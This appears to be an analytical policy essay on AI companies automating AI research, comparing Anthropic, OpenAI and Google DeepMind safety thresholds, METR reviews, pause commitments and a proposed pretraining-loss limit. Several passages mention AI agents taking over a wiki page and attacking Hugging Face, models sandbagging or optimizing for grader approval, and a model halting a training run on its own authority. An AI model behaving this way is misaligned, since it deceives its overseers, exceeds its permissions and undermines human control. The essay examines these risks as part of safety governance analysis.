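Automation also reduces the number of people whose cooperation a company needs. Building a frontier model has so far taken hundreds of skilled staff, any of whom could object, resign or alert the public. If agents did most of the work, a handful of executives and engineers could carry on without the rest. They might make a reckless decision, or secretly train a model to serve their own purposes. Anthropic's risk report rates the risk of someone deliberately misaligning a model as low, but outsiders can do little to check that rating.

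Disclosure has been uneven. Kahn reports that OpenAI failed to disclose that a separate group of its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki. Evidence of the takeover emerged in early September. Jurkovic and colleagues came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company had left out of its public risk report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticises Anthropic for a compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

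The obvious response is to give outsiders access, and companies have begun to do so. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR says they redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. Amodei has since promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

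Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. But its later reviews severely criticised Anthropic's evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that it lacks independence. Gyges seems right about authority. A bank supervisor has legal powers, whereas METR can look, report and object only as long as Anthropic allows it to. This access is better than secrecy, because other people can act on what METR finds, but it doesn't give any outsider the power to stop a training run.

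### Whether AI could help people keep up

The best argument for optimism is that a faster loop could also speed up work on controlling AI. Agents already review code, search transcripts and do some alignment research, which aims to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, agents far outperformed two human researchers. Pachocki, whom Kahn quotes, thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is "the need to build defensive systems". Kahn finds this circular, because the proposed defense against powerful AI is more powerful AI.

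The argument is circular but may still hold, because people can use a model they already trust to check the next one, and then use that one in turn if it passes. But the relative speed of building and safety work matters. Suppose that building a new model and making it safe each take people six months, and that AI works ten times as fast but can do only 80% of the building and half of the safety work. By Amdahl's law, building then takes 1.7 months and safety work takes 3.3. Both are faster, but a company that used to finish them together would now have to hold each finished model for more than six weeks, or release it with about half of the safety work done.

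Whether AI can do as much of the safety work depends largely on how much of that work software can score. No simple score shows whether a model is honest when nobody is watching. Even in the weak-to-strong study, where the agents had a score to aim for, their method transferred poorly. A model that optimizes for its grader's approval might produce alignment research that looks convincing but is wrong. It might also sandbag, or deliberately do worse work than it can. Anthropic's risk report treats one form of this, "diffuse sandbagging", as a separate danger, presumably because slightly worse work across many tasks would be hard to notice.

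People still decide what to train, scale up and deploy, which gives them a last chance to refuse, but they rely increasingly on tests that AI helped to write and results that AI summarised. Their approval protects them from a flawed model only if some of that evidence comes from a source the model couldn't have influenced. A long run of approvals could mean that the models were good or that nobody checked them carefully, so an evaluator should ask when the company last stopped or changed a project because of what its checks found, and who or what did the checking.

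Finally, a capable and well-aligned model might notice that a training run was going wrong and halt it. Anthropic raises the possibility that models could be "sufficiently wise to halt development" if they had not solved the alignment problem. This would be another form of later correction, so it would raise c. It could work even if the model had flaws of its own, as long as they didn't keep it from noticing its successor's. But it is least likely to work when people would need it most, when the successor has a serious flaw that the model shares and doesn't recognise as one. It also seems safer for a model to report its doubts to a person than to stop a run on its own authority, since people could not easily tell whether it was using good judgement or resisting changes it dislikes.

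### Where researchers disagree

Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025, and published the results in 2026. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The group broadly expected agents to get better at coding and mathematics, and to progress from assistants to developers that work on their own. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and how soon. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies.

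It is hard to know whose view deserves more weight. Company researchers see unreleased models and internal data, but their workplaces also attract people who expect rapid progress. The sample of 25 is small, and the interviews predate most of the evidence from 2026.

The same division appears in later comments to the Associated Press, in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that people have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next, and said that attempts to have models improve AI systems had brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thought companies were now much closer to such leaps and called the pursuit of full autonomy "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".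 Thickstun is right that the loop is not new, but the routes to losing control depend on how fast it runs and how much of it people still check, and both changed a good deal in 2026.

Field, Douglas and Krueger also found that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems most capable of AI research for their own use, unseen by the public. Almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent. They were split over whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that developers must not cross.

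## Setting a threshold and deciding whether it has been crossed

AI companies already set red lines for themselves through the thresholds in their safety policies. Setting a threshold in advance lets a company agree on its response before a product launch or a share sale depends on that decision. A threshold works only if the company measures something that changes early enough to leave time to respond, and if somebody is willing to announce that it has changed.

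### Tests, share of work or pace

Tests of ability give the earliest warning, because evaluators can run them before most staff have used a model. In its 2025 proposal for company safety policies, Forethought suggested picking ten AI R&D tasks so that any model able to speed up research a lot could do at least five of them without help. A score below five would then rule out a sudden acceleration. A score of five or more would be much weaker evidence that one was coming, since models often do well on set tasks long before they are useful for the rest of the work, so the company would have to investigate further or write a harder test.

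The share of work that AI does is the closest measure of how far the loop has closed, but it depends on how a company divides its work into tasks. If a company splits one automated task into five, the share rises even though AI is doing the same work as before.

Pace matters most to people outside the company who have to keep up. It is also the slowest measure, because a change in slope shows up only after several new models, and it can miss AI's contribution altogether. Suppose research has become so hard that progress would have fallen to half its old rate, but AI brings it back up. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, yet the graph shows a straight line. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that such a case would not cross its threshold, because the two effects might go on cancelling out. That is reasonable if the worry is runaway progress, but less so if the worry is that people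 check less of the work, since AI would be doing just as much of it whether or not the pace rose.

### Anthropic's current wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) combines a test of ability with a test of pace. Anthropic will consider its AI R&D threshold met if it determines that either of these holds:

1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
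2. AI progress has undergone "dramatic acceleration", probably because of automated AI R&D.

The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation is substantially responsible, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

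"Double" means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a 9× gain in "effective" scale. Doubling the rate would mean an 81× gain (9 × 9) in a year, and doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to achieve that.

Anthropic had no separate threshold for AI R&D until October 2024. In March 2025 it split that threshold in two, one for fully automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. It rewrote its whole policy in February 2026, then revised its definition of the threshold in April and July. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

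### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each have two levels for AI R&D. The table gives OpenAI's wording as of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's as of September 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so anyone applying them should look for a later version.

| Company | Level | Where the bar sits | What must follow |
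|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | As useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI | Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration level 1 | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |
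| Google DeepMind | Automation level 1 | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Stronger security still, and the same safety case |

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included self-improvement in a broader category called model autonomy, alongside a model's ability to survive and copy itself. The 2025 version made self-improvement its own category. In May 2024, Google DeepMind gave a tripling of algorithmic progress as its example of serious acceleration. It lowered the example to a doubling in February 2025 and dropped the number that September. Without a number, the company has more room to use judgement, and outsiders are less able to show that it judged wrongly.

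OpenAI placed GPT-5 below High in August 2025, and Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below both of its levels that November. Nearly all the evidence that AI is speeding up research came after those classifications. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 sounds a lot like the assistant in its definition of High, but announcing a product goal doesn't mean OpenAI has classified a model as High.

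OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. A company would pass Anthropic's threshold long before its progress reached five times the old rate. Crossing OpenAI's threshold also has much heavier consequences, which makes sense because a company can attach modest duties to a low threshold and drastic ones to a high one. A company with only a high threshold would have no duty to act while its pace tripled.

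### How much warning a bar leaves

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a doubled pace as "a potential early warning" of danger. The danger is a regime in which automated research compounds, producing an effective scaleup of 10³ to 10¹⁰ within a year. On the illustrative baseline of 9× a year, a 1,000× scaleup is 3.1 years of progress in one. So Anthropic's danger zone starts at about three times the old pace, which is not very far above the doubled pace that serves as the warning.

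If the pace itself keeps doubling every T months, the time between a bar b and a danger level d is

warning = T × log₂(d / b)

| The pace doubles every | Warning from a bar at 1.5× | Warning from a bar at 2× |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 2 months |

Nobody knows which row applies, or whether the pace will keep rising. But Anthropic publishes risk reports only every three to six months, and METR needed eleven weeks inside the company to reach an estimate. In the bottom row, a 2× threshold would give less than eleven weeks of warning.

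Forethought sets its warning lower than it first appears to. It regards software progress at three times its 2020–23 rate as dangerous and wants companies to treat a doubling as the warning sign. Anthropic's doubling covers software and training compute together. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total in Anthropic's example. Anthropic's warning therefore comes at the point that Forethought already calls dangerous. Forethought's own warning sign would correspond to an overall pace of 1.5×. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic starts at 1.5×, so if AI caused the acceleration, nearly the whole interval lies beyond that warning sign. (The two proposals use different baseline years, and the equal split between compute and software is only an illustration.)

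### What crossing the line would oblige Anthropic to do

Anthropic plans four main measures for models that cross its AI R&D threshold. It would complete ambitious research projects on security, log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, systematically test its models' alignment, and attack its own safeguards more effectively than outside bug hunters do. It would also publish risk reports covering these measures, subject to review by at least one outside expert. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is not close to having all of this in place, and that it would be inadequate even if Anthropic did.

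The policy also recommends tougher standards for the whole industry. A developer would have to make a strong case that nobody could use or steal its models to cause catastrophe, not even a state or an insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", and that the models had not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these standards if other developers don't. Until February 2026, its policy was not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment because if a careful company paused, careless ones might determine the pace of AI development.

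Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. The first is when it has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then hold back development until it can make the strong argument. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors at the frontier can make such an argument. It will then delay if necessary to match their safety. Neither case covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, where a binding promise would be most useful but also hardest to keep. For cases outside the promise, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

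### The February report

Anthropic's risk reports show how these rules work in practice. In February 2026 the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. Most of its autonomy tests were saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

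METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies a flaw in the survey's most important question, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. People who put the chance at 1% or at 45% would both have chosen that answer, so even if everyone chose it, the survey could not show that the chance was very low.

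At first, five of the 16 participants chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed people hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up on only the worrying answers can only make the result less worrying. Anthropic also told staff, in the survey's title and introduction, that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

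METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "<1%". Weak support is a problem even when the conclusion is right, because Anthropic would use the same procedure on the next model, for which the answer might be different.

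### The August report and METR's November review

With each model, Anthropic became less confident that the threshold had not been crossed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, the company judged that the model did not cross the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The main evidence was that staff used the model every day and did not think it was close to replacing employees, especially senior ones. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment.

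The August report, which covers models up to 15 July, gave measurements for both routes to the threshold. To measure progress towards replacing researchers, Anthropic used CoBench, a test in which a model tries to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%.

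CoBench is a clear improvement on asking 16 people. Its tasks come from real work, and Anthropic left out those that Mythos Preview could already do reliably. But Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so either a difference of a few points means little or the test measures something narrower than general research ability. A test built from solved problems also can't show whether a model would have noticed that a problem was worth solving. The 85% bar is Anthropic's own estimate, and a model might speed up research enormously while scoring well below it.

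The public report acknowledged that the pace had increased significantly but estimated that it had less than doubled. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", but rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company did so with noticeably less conviction than before, partly because the best tests were saturated.

In its review of 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The threshold is an early warning, so a model can cross it before catastrophic risk is high. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic should have declared the threshold crossed in August, when the company's private estimate was just below two.

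### Cotra's argument that the threshold is behind us

By November Anthropic was less sure that it was still below the line. In the filing for its share sale, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra argued the same week that it already had, reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic's threshold is met when it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and this is plausibly due to AI automating research.
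2. METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before.
3. METR judged that AI was most of the reason why the faster pace was continuing.
4. So Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

Step 3 is the safest, since the policy requires only that AI's role be plausible and METR thought it probable. Step 2 is more open to challenge. METR's main comparison was with Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained stretch. METR warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the best earlier stretch was 20% faster than the average, an acceleration of 1.9× becomes 1.6×.

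The policy's last clause requires a forecast, because the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck over the next year supports that forecast. Anyone who thinks 2026 brought a one-time jump as staff adopted agents would reject it.

The word "expect" makes Cotra's conclusion much easier to support, because a company that expects to double its old pace has met that part of the condition before any measurement confirms it. A company that says it "may imminently meet" such a threshold comes very close to saying that it already has. Her conclusion therefore seems likely to be right if expectations count, but uncertain if only observed progress does.

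### Comparing 1.9× with a bar of 2×

METR's analysis of Anthropic's capability index gave an acceleration of 1.9×, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The best estimate is below the 2× threshold, but much of the interval is above it, so the measurement can neither confirm nor rule out a crossing. Turning the interval into a probability requires an assumption about its shape. Treating 1.9× as the median and fitting each side of the curve separately to its end of the interval gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2×. Fitting one smooth curve to the two ends instead gives about 56%. Neither probability includes the uncertainty from METR's choice of assumptions, which moved the estimate between 1.1× and 2.9×.

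The verdict then depends on how the rule treats uncertainty:

| Rule | Has Anthropic crossed? |
|---|---|
| Act only if the whole interval is above 2× | No |
| Act if the best estimate is at least 2× | No, by a small margin |
| Act if there is at least a 10% chance of being above 2× | Yes |
| Act unless the whole interval is below 2× | Yes |

None of the company policies specifies which of these rules applies, even though the choice of rule matters more than the difference between 1.9 and 2.

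If future estimates are as precise as this one in relative terms, the whole interval will be above 2× only when the estimate reaches 2.5× (2 × 1.9/1.5), and below 2× only when the estimate is under 1.4× (2 × 1.9/2.8). An estimate between those values can't establish whether the threshold has been crossed. Better measurement would narrow this range, but a company that waited for proof might already be halfway from its warning to the start of its danger zone.

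### Who should carry the burden of proof

A threshold needs a rule for inconclusive evidence, and there is a strong case for deciding against the developer. The developer holds nearly all the evidence and controls what others can publish, as the redactions from METR's assessment showed. It also gains from continuing, while other people bear much of the risk. And if outsiders had to prove that a company had crossed its threshold, the company could protect itself by measuring badly.

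Anthropic used to accept something like this burden. From October 2024, its policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Under the current wording, a model crosses the AI R&D threshold if Anthropic determines that it does. When there is doubt, the new wording favours continuing as if the threshold had not been crossed, whereas the old wording would have favoured treating it as crossed.

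However, the measurements are so imprecise that a developer could show that it hadn't crossed the threshold only if its measured pace were below about 1.4×. A rule that strict would be triggered constantly, and people would stop responding to it. It would also penalise the companies that measure most carefully if their less careful competitors never published a number.

A sensible way to decide is to compare the costs of the two mistakes. If acting unnecessarily costs a, and failing to act after a real crossing costs b, then a company should act when the probability of a crossing is above

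a / (a + b)

If missing a crossing would be nine times as bad as acting too early, the company should act when the probability that the threshold has been crossed reaches 10%. At the 40% suggested above, it should act if missing a crossing would be at least one and a half times as bad. The measures that Anthropic attaches to its threshold are mostly logging, testing, security and outside review, which a careful company would want anyway. It is hard to argue that adopting them too early would be nearly as bad as adopting them too late. The same 40% would be weaker grounds for the halt that OpenAI attaches to its Critical level. The burden of proof should fall on the developer when the precautions are easy to take, and be shared more evenly as the required action becomes more disruptive.

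### Why thresholds fail

A threshold that relies on tests can fail when the tests stop being informative. In the clearest case, described in Anthropic's February report, this happened to the company's tests of autonomy, and it fell back on staff opinion, which is harder for outsiders to check and easier to influence. Tests are also becoming less informative outside the company, as Kinniment and colleagues at METR acknowledge in the title of their November update. A better policy would say in advance what follows when a test saturates. The most cautious choice is to assume that the model has the ability being tested until a new test shows otherwise, which gives the developer a reason to have that test ready.

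Vague terms cause trouble when the company has to apply them. Anthropic attaches a number to "dramatic acceleration", but not to "substantially attributable" or to its risk ratings of "very low" and "low". Mowshowitz complains that without strict definitions, the final rating rests on a general impression. In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and an outsider could not have predicted that decision from the policy.

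Companies can also move a threshold as their models approach it. In March 2025, fully automating entry-level research was enough to reach Anthropic's lower AI R&D threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 survey still included a question about replacing an entry-level researcher, and nearly a third of respondents initially did not call that unlikely. By July, the replacement test had changed to replacing the entire research staff. Anthropic had reasons for the change, and the current policy's threshold can also be met through acceleration, long before any researcher is replaceable. Anthropic also publishes every revision with an explanation, which is how outsiders know about the changes. But by August, according to Mowshowitz, a substantial number of its engineers thought models might fully replace junior staff within several months, so the old threshold would probably have been the next one crossed.

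Mowshowitz thinks companies should honour a threshold even when they believe a particular crossing shouldn't count. He would still let them loosen their rules, because otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but he wants a much higher standard for loosening a rule when a model is about to break it. One way to do this would be to apply a revision only to models that the company starts training after publishing the revision. The company could then correct a badly drafted rule without excusing the model that exposed the fault.

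The last problem is that developers judge themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on a risk report. One commenter in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion of the 2024 version, objected that a chief executive is "hugely incentivized" to deploy models. Another replied that under that version the chief executive only approves or rejects a written case that a model is below the threshold. That limits the chief executive's power somewhat, because someone has to write the case and others can read it. Anthropic now shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, can demand an outside review, though it had not done so for the August report.

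Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report covers models past the AI R&D threshold and its public version omits important information. The obligation begins only after Anthropic has decided that the threshold has been crossed, which is the decision that most needs checking. METR has reviewed the reports anyway, on improving terms. Anthropic could veto METR's review of the February report, and could still veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. For the November reviews, Anthropic could only redact, and METR could disclose when it had. These arrangements are good, but Anthropic chose them and could change them next year. A stronger rule would require an outside review whenever the company's own estimate came within, say, a quarter of the threshold, as the private August estimate did.

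### Whether a gradual process needs a line

A deeper objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. AI's share of research has risen step by step, and nothing special happens when acceleration goes from 1.97× to 2×. The growth equations do have a critical point, where returns to research pass 1, but a laboratory could pass it without any visible change in pace. On this view, a threshold also does harm, because a company can treat everything below it as safe and put its effort into disputing tiny differences in the measurement.

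The premises are right, but they don't show that companies should do without a line. Many useful rules draw lines through gradual processes. A driver just over the legal limit for alcohol is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, but a law against driving "too drunk" would be much harder to enforce. A rule needs a line so that the people bound by it know when they have to act and everyone else can tell whether they did. The line's exact position can be somewhat arbitrary, as long as it is early enough.

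The objection does count against having a single threshold that triggers many requirements. If they all take effect at 2×, a company has an incentive to report 1.97×. If instead it had to hire an outside reviewer at 1.25×, complete its logging at 1.5×, strengthen security at 1.75× and justify any further acceleration at 2×, small differences and mistakes in measurement would matter less. Anthropic says in its policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds with lighter requirements, but it has not yet added any for AI R&D.

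### Speed limits

Forethought goes further and proposes that companies put an explicit speed limit in their policies. A company would work out how fast it could safely improve its AI with its current procedures, and promise not to go faster. Suppose its tests and outside reviews take four months for each advance that used to take six months. The company could then safely progress at up to 1.5 times the old rate. If it found a way to do the same checks in three months, the limit would rise to twice the old rate.

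A speed limit is useful because it keeps applying and rises only when the company gets better at checking, whereas a threshold requires particular safeguards at a particular point and then lets the company accelerate as much as it likes. Forethought argues that a speed limit would also protect things that are easy to forget when drawing up safeguards, such as the time employees need to notice a broken promise and speak up. Competitors would have less reason to rush if they could rely on the company not to race ahead suddenly.

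Forethought gives speed limits lower priority than security, alignment and outside oversight. It would let a company exceed its limit if it would otherwise fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious" competitor, or write a new policy with a higher limit. The first exception might apply most of the time in a close race, and the second brings back the problem of companies moving their own limits. Each would be safer if someone outside the company had to agree to it.

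Measuring speed is the harder problem. Forethought wants companies to measure software progress every two months and to pause if they find three years of progress in 18 months that is plausibly due to AI, unless protections are in place. The long window guards against a fluke, but a company could exceed its limit for much of that time before the measurement showed it. If AI were very likely the cause, Forethought would accept a shorter window, one year of progress in six months. A company could also limit something it controls directly, such as how soon it trains one model after another or how much compute its research agents use. These limits are cruder than a limit on progress, since a better algorithm can speed up progress without breaking them, but a company knows immediately whether it has broken them.

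## Choosing whether to slow down or pause

Every slowdown, including a speed limit, depends on four decisions: what triggers it, what it limits, what lifts it, and who rules on disputes. Anthropic says a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who judges. The choice of what to limit matters just as much. If a company stops releasing models but keeps training them, it hasn't slowed the loop at all, and outsiders know less about what it has. If it stops training bigger models while its agents keep improving its algorithms, it may only be saving up progress for later.

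### What one company can do alone

A company can pause without waiting for a law or for its rivals to pause too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Kahn reports that OpenAI then added internal security restrictions because of early evidence that GPT-6 Astra was skilled at cyberattacks. Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk.

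OpenAI's own figures show what happened when it restricted Astra-class models. Use of that class fell by 59.2%, use of other classes rose by 17.2%, and the rise offset about 85% of the fall. If A is the earlier use of Astra-class models and B the earlier use of all others, then

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra-class models therefore made up about a quarter of all use before the restriction. For every 100 units of total use before the restriction, use of Astra-class models fell from 25.5 units to 10.4, while use of other models rose from 74.5 to 87.3. Total use fell by about 2%, to 97.7 units.

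A limit on one class of model can thus leave the total almost unchanged. Whether that counts as failure depends on the limit's purpose. If OpenAI wanted to keep a model that is dangerously good at hacking out of most jobs, the restriction largely worked. If the aim had been to slow research, the result would look poor, though better than the 2% figure implies, because a unit of a weaker model probably does less useful work. If the other models were half as useful per unit, useful work would have fallen by 14%.

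The figures also don't prove that staff moved their work from one class to the other. Spending on agents at OpenAI was doubling about every month, and at that rate a rise of 17.2% takes about a week. Some of the rise might have happened anyway, and if so, the restriction left use more than 2% lower than it would otherwise have been. A company that wants to slow its research needs to limit total use, or the research itself, and not only the newest model.

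Anthropic chose to delay the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety work. No incident prompted the delay, according to a passage by Dario Amodei reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would be about half of a three-month lead.

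But the delay leaves Anthropic's existing models in use. The strongest, an unreleased model from November, scores 186.3 on the company's capability index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, its best public model. Anthropic can keep using the unreleased model for research and improving it with reinforcement learning.

Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that aims to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors evidently didn't expect the delays to cost the company much.

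The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is hopelessly small. He had compared Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course is to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, now says he should have written 85 instead of 50. He assumes six more generations of Claude after full recursive self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait.

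Häggström is right about the size of the delay at today's pace, but a fixed wait has the advantage of slowing development more as the loop gets faster. If each model has to wait before it can help build the next, the loop can run at most 26 times a year with a 14-day wait, six times with a 60-day wait, or four times with a 90-day wait. A 14-day wait changes little when a new generation arrives every two months, but it would substantially slow a company whose models could otherwise build their successors in a week. It would not limit how large an advance each generation makes.

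### Promises that depend on other companies

A company that pauses alone gives up some of its lead and may not reduce the danger much. Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory would change which company leads but wouldn't create the wider deliberation that is missing. In June 2026 it said it expected to slow or temporarily halt its own development if its rivals "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same.

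The condition removes the main reason to refuse, the fear of stopping while others carry on, but it also gives every other company a veto. Suppose a company will pause only if four rivals do, and each is 80% likely to agree, independently of the rest. All four agree only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Anthropic doesn't say which companies count as "near the frontier" or how long a pause would last, and nobody can yet verify a pause to the standard it has in mind. Until someone settles these points, the statement commits Anthropic to very little.

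More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* open letter, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development deliberately (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). The letter asks for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown, so people can sign it even if they disagree about whether to slow down now.

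In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He added that progress would still seem fast. His November sequel set out five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

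Between the two essays, the White House obtained a different kind of agreement. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Axios summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. The signatories also agreed to develop safety standards together, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since presented a limit on pretraining loss as a way to do that.

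### A shared limit on pretraining loss

The proposal came from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's loss figures on 22 November and argued that developers should use the same measure to compare models and set safety standards. To compute the loss, a company gives a model some text that it hasn't seen, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

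loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.70 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought.

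There may be little time to agree on the first limit. OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase, where GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761 and an unreleased November model scores 0.732. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen seven times as fast since February, by about 0.156 a year. At the recent rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four months. Reaching those levels at the old rate would take about a year and a half and nearly two and a half years.

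The estimate of the recent rate comes from a few models and a small set of test data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend in the graph is a measurement artefact (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible.

Comparing losses between companies is harder than tracking one company's loss over time. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 1,000 on the same passage. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56. If companies had to stop when their loss fell below 0.70, only the second would have to stop.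 Measuring loss per character instead would solve this problem, as long as both companies used the same passage and neither had trained on it.

### What a loss limit would miss

Anthropic answered on 4 December. Kaplan published the company's loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but he listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 gives his figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

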